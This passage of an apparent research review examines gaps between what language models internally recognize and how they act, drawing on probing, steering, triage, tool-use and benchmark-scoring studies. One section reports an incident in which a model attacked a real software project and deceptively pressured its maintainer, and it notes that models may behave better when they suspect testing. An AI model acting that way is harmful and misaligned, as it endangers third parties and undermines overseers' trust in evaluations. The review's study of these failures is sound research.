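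*STOCKTAKE* therefore gives good evidence that naming the right problem is not enough to manage it well, but weaker evidence about where the process fails after that.

### Answering without a needed tool

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the simpler choice of whether to answer a question directly or use a tool first. They gave four small open models from 2024 and 2025 a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for 817 factual questions.

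Whether a model needs a tool depends on what it can do alone, so the researchers had each model answer every question ten times without one. If it made even one mistake, they counted the tool as necessary. Then they offered the tool and recorded whether the model used it. The table shows how often the models answered without a tool they needed, calculated from the counts in the paper.

| | Arithmetic | Factual questions |
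|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 70% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 74% |

Qwen3-8B's figure for arithmetic was low partly because the model used the calculator very often, including on 45 percent of the problems it could reliably solve alone.

These figures are not error rates, because a model that answers correctly nine times out of ten without a tool still counts as needing one under the researchers' definition.

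Cheng and colleagues used a linear probe on the models' internal activity at the end of the question, just before the response began, to look for information about whether the model needed a tool. The judgment and the action therefore belong to the same context. Because the models' output never included this judgment, the gap is between internal activity and action rather than between a model's words and its actions.

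In the two models the researchers examined this way, the probe was right in most cases where the model chose wrongly about using the tool. When the researchers used the probe to force or block tool use on new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's wrong choices fell from 42 to 9 percent and Llama 3.1 8B's from 38 to 15 percent. These figures include both unnecessary tool use and failures to use a necessary tool.

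The probe picked up something useful, but that may not have been a belief about the model's own limits. Hard arithmetic problems tend to be longer and contain bigger numbers, so a probe could use those features to predict the need for a calculator. The wording of a factual question is a weaker sign of its difficulty, and the same method helped less on those questions, reducing wrong choices from 30 to 20 percent for Qwen and from 29 to 16 percent for Llama.

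### Recognizing harm and causing it

An unnecessary search does little harm, but agents can also take actions that harm other people. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

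The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

The model made this judgment in a different context from the attack, so it may have recognized the harm and attacked anyway, or it may not have considered the harm until someone asked. To tell which happened, researchers would need evidence of what the model was considering when it attacked.

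The model may also not have believed the target was real, even after the researchers said it was. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may therefore have behaved better partly because they suspected they were being watched.

### Stated values and choices

In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared the values that models and people profess with the choices they make. They used a standard questionnaire covering ten values, such as security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. Respondents rate how much each of 40 short descriptions is like them.

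The researchers then built ValAct-15k, a set of 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts by people seeking advice. In one post, a mother is upset that her ex-husband plans to introduce their three-year-old son to his new partner without consulting her. Each of the four options reflects a different value. One option is to insist on being consulted about all such plans, and another is to propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed.

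Ten models from 2024 and 2025 answered the questionnaire and the scenarios in separate conversations. The correlation between the values they stated and the values their choices reflected averaged 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no linear relationship. For 47 Americans who took the questionnaire and answered about 110 of the scenario questions, it was 0.41. Each correlation covers only ten values, so the difference between people and models is too small to mean much. By this measure, people also show a mismatch between their stated values and their choices.

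The mismatch may not be a failure to act on one's values, either. Someone who cares deeply about tradition can still think a calm conversation is the best way to settle a disagreement between parents. The results suggest that some options were simply better advice. The models' choices reflected nearly the same mix of values, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between any two models, and the average for the human participants had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average. Individual people differed much more, and some pairs chose in nearly opposite ways. The "actions" were also only selections from a list, with no consequences for those choosing.

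A second experiment came closer to measuring a case-level gap. Huang and colleagues gave four of the models a value and asked which option best fit it. The models were right 88.7 percent of the time. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the same models to answer as a person who strongly held that value, and the models chose the matching option less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest average drop, at 3.9 percent, and its drop reached 6.6 percent when the value was achievement.

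On questions where a model had already identified the matching option, its accuracy fell by up to 10 percent when it played the role, so even in the worst case it still chose that option about nine times out of ten. Some of the other choices may have been reasonable too, since even a very ambitious person doesn't always put achievement first in a family argument.

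## Information inside the network that does not reach the answer

Huang and colleagues compared two sets of answers from the same model. Other researchers, as in the studies of diabetes risk and tool use, look for information in the network's activity that doesn't affect what the model writes, and try to work out why.

### How a linear probe works

A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model from 2024, uses 3,584 numbers and 28 layers. To build a linear probe, researchers record these numbers for cases whose correct labels they know, then fit a weight to each number. The probe's score for a new case is

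Score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

where the h's are the model's numbers and the w's are the weights. The model itself doesn't change.

Researchers usually rate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 50 percent. If two dangerous cases score 9 and 6 and two harmless ones score 7 and 2, the probe orders three of the four dangerous-harmless pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 75 percent. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, not on any threshold for calling a case dangerous.

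A successful probe is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that probes can also be accurate on a large enough network with random weights. In their simulation, a probe could recover the two quantities behind each input almost perfectly from about 100 internal numbers.

A probe may also pick up little more than the wording of the input. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both a classifier that sees just the text and a constant guess of the more common label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) made a similar comparison on 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes of Llama 3.1 8B identified the kind of capability a request needed in 79 percent of cases, compared with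 about 62 percent for text-based classifiers.

### Hazards that the answers missed

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, used probes to study medical triage. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction, and asked it whether each case contained a hazard and what to do about it. The model identified 65 of the 144 hazards (45 percent), while the best probe had an AUROC of 98.2 percent. They subtracted one figure from the other and reported the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions.

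They then tried four ways to correct the answers by changing the internal activity. The first used a different model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through 33,732 labeled medical concepts that researchers can adjust by hand. The second used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that splits a model's activity into thousands of features, and turned up the 20 features most strongly associated with hazards. The other two, which were nearly identical, pushed the activity at layer 22 or layer 23 in the direction from its average for missed hazards to its average for caught ones.

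| Method | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting concepts | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Turning up features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push at layer 22 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Push at layer 23 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 missed hazards but lost 29 correct detections, so choosing the relevant concepts made no clear difference. Turning up random features changed nothing either, which suggests this kind of edit was too weak to affect the answers. The two pushes worked only at high strength, and at a lower strength each lost as many correct detections as it gained.

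Even the best result is hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues calculated the direction of the push from the same hazards they tested it on. Their comparison also leaves out the 256 harmless cases, so it doesn't count false alarms. A push that made the model call every message urgent would fix every missed hazard without losing any correct detections.

### How much the probe reveals

The 53-point figure compares AUROC with the share of hazards caught. These are different quantities, so the figure does not measure the size of a gap. A model could rank every hazard above every harmless case and still catch only 45 percent of the hazards if its threshold were too high. On accuracy, which allows a fairer comparison, the probe scored 96 percent and the answers scored 70 percent. Always answering "no hazard" would have scored 64 percent.

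The probe also had an easy clue. Physicians wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of those contained hazards. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes, and only 12 of those contained hazards. A probe that could only tell written cases from real messages would already do well. The paper does not report how well, but the answer follows from its case counts:

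- The hazard is a written case and the harmless case is a real message in 132/144 × 188/256 = 67.3 percent of pairs. The probe orders these correctly.
- Both cases come from the same source in 132/144 × 68/256 + 12/144 × 188/256 = 30.5 percent of pairs. These are ties and count half.

The AUROC from source alone is therefore 67.3 + 30.5/2, or about 83 percent.

Differences in source can't explain the whole result, however. Pairs of two written cases make up 24 percent of all pairs. Even if all the probe's errors were in these pairs, it would still have ordered about 92 percent of them correctly.

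Vocabulary might explain more of it. The probe used an average over all the words in a case, and its AUROC was already 96 percent at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. Words such as "overdose" may have been enough to identify many hazards. Basu and colleagues did not compare the probe with a classifier that saw only the text.

The 45 percent figure also understates how good the model's answers were. A program counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor" or "same day." But in the prompt, the message came from a care coordinator, so the model often wrote phrases like "contact the patient's healthcare provider," which were not on the list. A longer list raised the share of hazards caught to 73 percent, so at least 40 of the 79 "missed" hazards now counted as caught. Some of the 19 corrections may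 therefore only have changed the phrasing.

The probe seems to have worked on the hazards that the answers missed. Even if all of its ordering errors involved those 79 hazards, it would still have ranked them above harmless cases about 97 percent of the time. The network's activity therefore contained information that could separate these hazards from harmless cases, whether or not the model used it.

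### Reading information and changing behavior

Even when a probe reads a concept well, pushing the model's activity along the probe's direction may not change the model's behavior much. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains why. Suppose a concept raises two internal numbers by 2 each, but unrelated variation gives the first a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. If the two numbers vary independently, the best probe divides each increase by that number's variance, which gives weights of 0.5 and 2. It relies mostly on the second number because the first is noisier. But the concept raises both numbers equally, so a push that imitates it should do the same.

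Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three open models on two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for changing behavior was closer to the plain difference between averages than the best direction for probing was. This can't fully explain the poor triage results, because Basu and colleagues already used a difference between averages for their pushes at layers 22 and 23.

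*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a similar split in four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. A probe could perfectly separate invented names from real ones, but shifting the models' activations along the probe's direction barely affected whether they made up facts about the names. Shifting them along a different direction, associated with refusing to answer, changed the models' behavior, but that direction separated the names poorly.

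*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested 29 versions of such edits on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,273 medical exam questions. The edits targeted questions that the model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. None of them reliably raised accuracy. In three trials they changed 38 to 56 percent of answers, but they made at least about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The signal was already weak, since the probe for these errors was right 71.6 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent for a constant guess.

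A similar probe was more useful when Liu used its score directly and didn't have to find an edit that would make the model act on it. Liu withheld the 40 percent of answers that the probe scored as least reliable, and accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher. Cheng and colleagues also had some success when they used a probe's score directly to decide whether a model should use a calculator.

### Where the model picks a letter

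A model's triage advice can change when it has to choose a letter instead of answering in free text. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examines the source of this difference in three small open models. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find three features in each model that respond to medical text but rarely to other text. These features were most active during the patient description, but were inactive in all 60 cases at the last position before the model wrote its letter.

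The researchers also trained probes to tell whether emergency care was an acceptable answer.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC, description of the patient | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Probe AUROC, just before the letter | 87% | 84% | 53% |
| Correct letters, of 60 | 33 | 49 | 45 |

Just before the answer letter, the probe of Qwen3-8B did little better than chance, yet the model chose the correct letter 45 times. Always answering C would have scored 38, but Qwen also correctly chose home care for 5 of the 8 patients who could stay home. Information about urgency evidently reached its answers in a form or by a route that the probe did not detect. The probe used only the autoencoder's features from one layer, which reproduced Qwen's activity with an error of about 34 percent.

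Another tool, which translates internal activity into sentences, gave less stark results for Gemma 3 12B. Just before the answer letter, its descriptions were mainly about the multiple-choice format, but all 60 also mentioned medical content.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format matters mostly when the model selects its answer, not while it reads the case. Part of this result was inevitable because these models process text from left to right. The instructions about letters came after the case description, so they couldn't have affected how the model processed it.

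Changing which letter stood for which level of care provides better evidence. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 55 percent with the original arrangement to an average of 70 percent across all the other possible arrangements, close to its 72 percent in free text. Much of that model's trouble therefore came from matching its advice to the letters. The two larger models did better with letters than in free text, and rearranging the letters made little difference to them. Editing features linked to the format changed at most 2 of Gemma 3 4B's 60 answers, so the mechanism remains unknown.

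### Beliefs and moves in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal gap in an agent that moves around a map. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. At each step, it saw the whole map, reasoned in writing and moved one square.

The researchers used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. They inferred how much it valued each possible state from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is then

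Gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

with both values calculated from the estimated beliefs. In the paper's worked example, moving up is worth 3.95 and moving right is worth 2.47, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first. Yet on states not seen in training, the probes' accuracy at identifying the exact position fell from 35 percent before reasoning to 13 percent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the model's beliefs without making the beliefs more precise. But the probes used after reasoning read only its last three tokens, which may contain less about the map because the model is about to name its move.

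The inferred values are also rough. With four moves to choose from, they predicted only 29 percent of moves before reasoning and 45 percent after. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from a wrong estimate of the model's goal.

Three decisions in which the model walked into a wall provide more direct evidence. When asked separately, the model correctly said each time that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. In 161 instances, the preference changed from a best move to a worse one, and in 66 of these the model correctly answered all six questions about the neighboring walls, the key and the door. But those six facts don't determine the best route to the goal, so the questions were not sufficient by Li and colleagues' condition. The model may have misjudged something it wasn't asked about.

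Okcu and colleagues then tried to control the moves by adding a sentence to the model's reasoning that named a different move as correct. This switched the preferred move every time the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, and 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6 percent of cases.

Changing the internal activity did much less. Pushing it toward a particular move at the end of the reasoning produced that move 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than a random push. Replacing all the activity at up to 12 final tokens with activity from another decision produced the intended move 20.8 percent of the time. The model could still use the rest of the written reasoning, which may have limited the effect. The researchers had also chosen this site because they could read from it how settled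 the model was on a move, rather than which move it preferred. They caution that other edits might work better.

### Answering before checking the question

In *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026) blame one kind of gap on the way language models write. Their dataset, FaultyScience, contains more than 15,000 faulty science questions collected from about 100 students. One question gives a classifier's accuracy as 95 percent, its precision as 90 percent and its recall as 85 percent on balanced data, and asks for the F1 score. GPT-4 calculated 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, it correctly replied that the three figures can't all be true. With that precision and recall, the accuracy would be about 88 percent.

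The table shows how often four models from 2023 and 2024 pointed out the fault in 1,000 test questions.

| | GPT-4 | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked to answer | 34.9% | 10.8% | 14.0% | 10.2% |
| Also told to mention problems | 48.6% | 40.1% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Asked if there was a problem | 88.1% | 95.0% | 90.8% | 75.2% |

The last row probably overstates recognition. Every test question was faulty, so a model that always found a problem would score 100 percent.

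Ahn and colleagues trace the gap to the way models generate text, choosing each word based on the ones before it. Once a model has written "F1 =", a calculation is the most likely continuation. The model never separately decides whether to answer the question or object to it, so its ability to recognize the fault never affects the response.

The figures in the table don't establish this explanation. The same models objected more often when told to mention problems, although they still wrote word by word. Some of the answers may also reflect a preference for being helpful. One question wrongly equates quenching with tempering, two ways of treating metal, and then asks how enthalpy applies to metalworking. GPT-4 ignored the mistake and explained enthalpy. It should have corrected the mistake, but its explanation could still be useful.

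The proposed remedy, DeIllusionLLM, makes the model begin with a marker that selects either diagnosis or answering. Ahn and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B on its own diagnoses and answers to the faulty questions, using

Loss = loss on the marker + average loss on the remaining tokens

In ordinary training, the marker in a 201-token response would have little influence. Here it counts as much as the other 200 tokens combined.

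When simply asked to answer, Qwen pointed out the fault in 10.8 percent of the test questions before training and 67.8 percent after. Its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions without deliberate faults, barely changed. Qwen therefore learned to object much more often without a stronger model to imitate.

It is less clear that the model learned when to object. Each training question had been judged faulty by at least one reviewer and appeared once with a diagnosis and once with an answer, so the training didn't show the model which questions deserved which response. Because answers had 0.6 times the weight of diagnoses, the loss on the marker is lowest when the model gives diagnosis a probability of 1/(1 + 0.6), or 62.5 percent, on every training question.

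A version trained on GPT-4's outputs chose the diagnosis marker for 54 percent of the faulty questions, but also for 20 percent of the GPQA questions and 32 percent of a set of sound questions about causation. It still answered most of those sound questions. On the faulty questions, about a third of the responses that diagnosed a problem had begun with the marker for answering. The model could evidently still switch from answering to diagnosing after choosing a marker, which counts against the idea that the opening of a response commits it to an answer.

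## Cases in which models act better than they diagnose

A correct action doesn't always require a correct diagnosis. In the household and game tasks, models sometimes chose the right action after misreading a fact, and some agents restored online services whose faults they had misdiagnosed. Experiments on simulated organisms show this more clearly and help explain it.

### Repairing a system without finding the fault

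In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models simulated organisms, each with a hidden fault. Each organism has 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity, three outside signals, and three measurable traits, such as a stress index. The fault is a gene stuck at high or low activity, or a signal that never switches off, and it pushes at least one trait out of its healthy range. All the names are invented, so a model can't rely on biological facts from its training data.

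The model can run up to 31 experiments, in which it can block, weaken or boost genes, or switch on signals, and see how the traits change. It must then commit to a diagnosis of the fault before it can test a repair, so it can't use the repair results to revise its diagnosis.

The table shows the results on 20 organisms of medium difficulty. A diagnosis gets half credit if it names the right gene or signal but the wrong type of fault.

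| | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 10% |
| Program that blocks each gene once | 10% | 70% |
| Program that knows the form of the equations | 10% | 65% |
| Random choices | 7.5% | 20% |
| No intervention | – | 15% |

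Opus repaired all 20 organisms but fully diagnosed at most 11. In at least 9 cases, its repair worked even though its diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. This is the reverse of the usual gap, in which a model diagnoses a case correctly but chooses the wrong action.

Doing nothing scored 15 percent because in 3 of the 20 organisms, the abnormal trait was so close to its healthy range that random noise could move it into that range. A model has to score well above 15 percent to show that it repaired anything, and GPT-4o did not. GPT-4.1 did, but with only 20 organisms, the uncertainty ranges for its two scores overlap. The gap between the two scores is clear for the first four models in the table.

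An agent can repair an organism without finding the fault because the fault may be several steps away from the trait it disturbs, and the agent can intervene at any of those steps. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), which describes the simulation, reports a case in which gene G018 was stuck at low activity, but Opus 4.6 concluded that another gene, G012, was stuck at high activity. Blocking G012 compensated for the real fault and returned every trait to normal.

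Finding such a repair may also take less reasoning than finding the fault. An agent experiments on the faulty organism before diagnosing it, so it can notice which intervention returns the abnormal trait to its healthy range and repeat it. A program that blocked each gene once repaired more organisms than three of the language models did, although it diagnosed only 10 percent of the organisms.

To diagnose a fault, an agent has to predict what each possible fault would do in an experiment and compare the predictions with the result. Gogleva and colleagues studied organisms where several faults could explain the first readings but further experiments could distinguish them. In 91 percent of sessions, the model ran at least one experiment that could distinguish the true fault from a rival explanation, yet it diagnosed the fault correctly in only 30 percent of those sessions.

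The researchers then showed the models a full record of experiments and two candidate faults. When the record included the result each fault would produce, the models picked the right fault 88 to 100 percent of the time. When they had to predict those results themselves, they were right 51 to 74 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. In medicine, choosing a treatment usually requires predicting what would happen under different conditions. Here the diagnosis required those predictions instead, while the agent could observe the effect of an action directly.

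A repair that only compensates for a fault can fail when conditions change. Suppose a trait is the sum of what genes A and B contribute. B always contributes 20, and a healthy A contributes 20 when food is scarce and 40 when it is plentiful. A fault locks A's contribution at 40. When food is scarce, the trait is 60 instead of 40, and blocking B brings it back to 40. When food becomes plentiful, the trait should rise to 60, but with B blocked it stays at 40.

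The repair can also hide a fault that is getting worse. Iron tablets can correct anemia caused by a slowly bleeding bowel tumor while the tumor keeps growing. The simulated faults never progress, and the researchers tested each repair only under the conditions the agent had worked in, so the study can't show how many repairs would have lasted. The team has fixed problems in the simulation since these experiments and warns that some of the numbers may change.

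### Listing possible diseases and naming the right one

Whether models act better than they diagnose can also depend on which part of diagnosis a test measures. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026, *JAMA Network Open*) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages. The models first had to select all the diseases that could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis). They then answered questions about which tests to order, which disease the patient had and how to manage it.

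The models did worst on differential diagnosis (listing possible diseases), where they often failed to answer more than 80 percent of the questions fully correctly. They did better on managing patients, and best on the final diagnosis (naming the disease once they had the facts).

Listing possible diseases and settling on one serve different purposes. For a patient with chest pain, a doctor might list a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta and acid reflux. The chance of a tear may be only 1 percent, but it belongs on the list because missing it could be fatal and a scan can rule it out. Once the scan and blood tests are back, usually only one disease fits. The initial list, called a differential diagnosis, is therefore partly a decision, since it depends on how bad it would be to miss each disease.

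The scoring also made the lists harder to get right. A model got full credit only if it chose every right option and no wrong one. A model that judged each of 15 options correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole question right only 21 percent of the time. On a measure that apparently gave partial credit, the models were only about 13 percentage points less accurate on differential diagnosis than on management, and about 8 points less accurate on management than on the final diagnosis.

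Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early. They may be right, but the failure rates don't distinguish this error from listing too many diseases, which would also lose full credit. The cases are public, so the models may have seen the answers in training. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off.

In *ClinEnv*, the simulated hospital, models did much worse on management than on diagnosis. One likely reason for the difference is that they had to choose specific drugs from hundreds, while the MSD questions have a short list of options.

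### Noticing a problem without a prompt

Rao's and Gogleva's teams both told the models that there was something to diagnose, but at work people often have to notice that themselves. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tested 16 models on 223 professional tasks, many of which look routine but contain a hidden difficulty.

In one task, the model has to write a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer who is driving colleagues away. His file shows that he once sued an employer for wrongful termination and that he alone runs three critical systems. The plan could therefore become evidence in court. A goal such as "participate in code reviews" is risky because he could claim that his colleagues refused to cooperate. The task includes no warning about this, and all the leading models wrote a conventional plan.

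The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 61 (27.9 percent) of the 219 tasks with a valid result. Each task usually has five mandatory criteria, and a response that misses any of them scores zero. On the tasks it failed, Opus still met about 60 percent of the separate criteria for thoroughness, so much of its work was competent even when it missed what Maloo considers the real problem.

This all-or-nothing rule partly explains the low pass rate. The criteria also test actions, not just recognition. A model could notice the risk of a lawsuit and still include a goal that depends on the engineer's colleagues.

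According to Maloo, the models can explain the relevant concepts when asked directly. But Maloo did not rerun the tasks with a hint, and acknowledges that doing so would be necessary to tell whether models fail to notice the problem or can't solve it. The study also has no human scores for comparison and relies on a single model as judge.

In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared prompted and unprompted recognition on simpler tasks, using 1,200 math problems with planted errors. One problem gives the share of a library's books that are in German as 10 percent and later as 20 percent. When asked only to solve the problems, GPT-4o pointed out the error in 11.0 percent of them and o4-mini in 4.0 percent. When the models were also told to check for errors, the rates rose to 57.4 percent for GPT-4o and 74.2 percent for o4-mini. Both models are now old, so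 the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

A model that doesn't mention an error may still have detected it. On the easiest problems, o4-mini's responses were more than twice as long when the problem contained an error, which suggests the contradiction caused difficulty. The researchers also found that some reasoning models detected an inconsistency while reasoning but left it out of the answer. The difference between prompted and unprompted recognition therefore partly reflects whether models report a problem, which is itself an action.

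Telling a model to look for errors also works better for some errors than for others. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models checking a chain of reasoning found contradictions every time but omissions only 28.4 percent of the time. Some *KWBench* tasks depend on noticing an omission. In one, a summary of a planned sale lists six enthusiastic contacts at the customer's company but nobody from purchasing or legal. A general instruction to check for problems might not help much with such tasks.

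Newer models often notice an unstated obstacle without being prompted to look for one, but they also act as if there were obstacles when there are none. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, started from a question that spread online in February 2026 about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Most models said to walk, although the car has to be there. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit removes such an obstacle, for example by changing a couch that is too heavy to carry to a lamp.

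| | Allowed for the obstacle when there was one | Acted as if there was one when there wasn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

The ten models tested did worst on questions like the car wash question, where something has to be at the destination. They accounted for the obstacle in 73 percent of those responses, compared with at least 92 percent for every other type. Telling models to list the necessary conditions first barely helped. GPT-5.4 identified real obstacles about as often as before, and its false alarm rate rose by 5 percentage points.

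*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) reports a much larger effect from such prompts, a drop of about 40 points in accuracy on the obstacle-free questions. Some of that drop may come from grading errors. In *The Model Says Walk*, a judge model that had been told about the obstacle marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the obstacle-free questions as wrong.

Models can therefore seem better at recognizing a problem in a test than they would be in use. This can happen when a legal test names the issue to look for, and also in the many medical and security tests that ask whether a case contains a hazard or whether an alert is an attack. The results on hidden obstacles suggest that the effect is smaller for everyday problems, where the best models need little help to notice what matters.

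### When the usual order reverses

Feedback can improve a model's actions without improving its diagnosis. If each attempted repair has an independent 40 percent chance of working, an agent that can see whether a repair worked and try again will succeed within three attempts 78 percent of the time. But the feedback has to measure whether the fault is fixed, since a restart can clear an alert and leave the fault in place.

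Choosing an action is also easier when there are few options or when several are adequate. In Gogleva and colleagues' study, a medium-difficulty organism has 43 possible faults, only one of which counts as the correct diagnosis. There are 63 possible single interventions, but more than one may work.

A model that isn't told what to look for can miss the problem and still act well if the routine action happens to suit the situation. For example, a conventional improvement plan would be fine for most engineers, but not for one who is preparing to sue.

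In medicine, the same action can be right for several conditions. A person with sudden, severe chest pain should call an ambulance whether the cause is a heart attack, a clot in the lung or a torn aorta, so a chatbot can give the right advice without knowing the cause. Doctors at the hospital do need to know it, because blood thinners, which can save a patient with a clot, can kill one with a torn aorta.

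## Training data, scoring and deeper limits as explanations

Models usually diagnose a situation better than they act on it, but sometimes the reverse is true, and an explanation should account for both. The main candidates are how tests score actions, the text models learn from, and limits in how models combine facts, plan and weigh downsides. If scoring causes the gap, the gap should shrink when a test accepts every good action. If training data causes it, the gap should shrink when models learn from better examples. A deeper limit should produce a gap even when the scoring is fair and the prompt contains every fact the model needs.

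### The arithmetic of a single reference answer

Suppose three treatments are reasonable for a patient. Of 100 experts, 50 would choose treatment A, 30 would choose B and 20 would choose C. The only correct answer on a test is the choice of one of these experts, picked at random. A model that always answers A has a 50 percent chance of being marked correct, and no other strategy does better.

A model that chooses as the experts do, picking A half the time, B 30 percent of the time and C 20 percent of the time, has an expected score of

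0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38

or 38 percent. All its choices are acceptable, but the test marks 62 percent of them wrong. A second expert would also score 38 percent on average.

Suppose that 90 of the experts agree on the diagnosis and the other 10 all favor one alternative. A model that gives each diagnosis as often as the experts do scores 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. The model would appear 44 percentage points worse at treatment than at diagnosis, even though its answers were indistinguishable from the experts' on both.

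If a share pᵢ of experts chooses option i, the highest expected score is the largest pᵢ, and a model that chooses each option as often as experts do scores the sum of the pᵢ². That sum is also the chance that two randomly chosen experts agree, so test designers can estimate it by having a second expert answer the same cases, and then compare models with that figure instead of with 100 percent.

### How often experts agree

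In *ClinEnv*, the simulated hospital, the reference answer is what one hospital team did, so nobody knows how often a second team would have matched it. The developers acknowledge that a reasonable alternative can count as a miss, but they say this doesn't affect comparisons between models.

The drug scores may mostly measure luck in guessing which order came next. All seven models scored between 0.07 and 0.10 on drugs. The highest score came from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024 whose questions brought out only 14 percent of the key facts. GPT-5.4 brought out 43 percent and scored slightly lower on drugs, though it was well ahead on diagnosis, at 0.51 to 0.37. If the drug score measured skill in prescribing, GPT-5.4 would probably be ahead there too.

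Some of the score also depends on knowing the hospital's habits. About 79 percent of the drug decisions in *ClinEnv* were to start a drug, rather than stop, switch or adjust one. A program with no clinical judgment that always answered "start" would have chosen the right type of action more often than GPT-5.4, which did so 56 percent of the time.

There is little direct evidence of how often doctors agree. In the tests with reworded patient messages, physicians matched the majority view only slightly more often than they would have by always giving the more common answer. In psychiatric triage, clinicians agreed less with one another on intermediate levels of urgency. Both results concern the choice of care, so they can't show whether doctors agree more on diagnoses.

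The eye-care study compared diagnoses and management plans on the same cases, but its judges were language models. They agreed closely on whether a diagnosis was correct but much less on whether a management plan was complete. If doctors differ in the same way, much of the medical gap comes from scoring. Testing this would require several doctors to diagnose and treat the same patients independently.

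### When any working action counts

The scoring explanation is fairly well supported by tests that accept any successful action. In *SREGym*, where any repair that restored the online service counted, average scores showed no consistent gap between diagnosis and repair. But even with this scoring, the agents failed to repair some individual services they had diagnosed correctly.

Simulators also let researchers measure how much harm an error does, and Li and colleagues did this for the wrong actions of 14 fast systems. In the cooking game, 20 percent of wrong actions that followed a misread fact made the task impossible to finish, compared with 6 percent when the system had answered every factual question correctly. In the navigation game, 58 percent of errors after a misreading added at least two steps, compared with 44 percent of errors after a correct reading. In household chores, however,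 errors after a correct reading were slightly more harmful.

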